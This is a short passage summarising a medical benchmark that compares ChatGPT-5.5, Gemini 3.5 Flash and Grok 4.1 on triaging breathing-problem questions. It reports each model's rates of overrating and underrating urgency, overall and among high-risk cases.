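Some medical benchmarks already report the direction of errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on questions about breathing problems. All three overrated urgency at similar rates, between 5.3% and 7.3% of answers, but ChatGPT underrated it in 4.7% of answers, Gemini in 9.3% and Grok in 13.3%. Among high-risk cases, the underrating rates were 8%, 16% and 22%, respectively.
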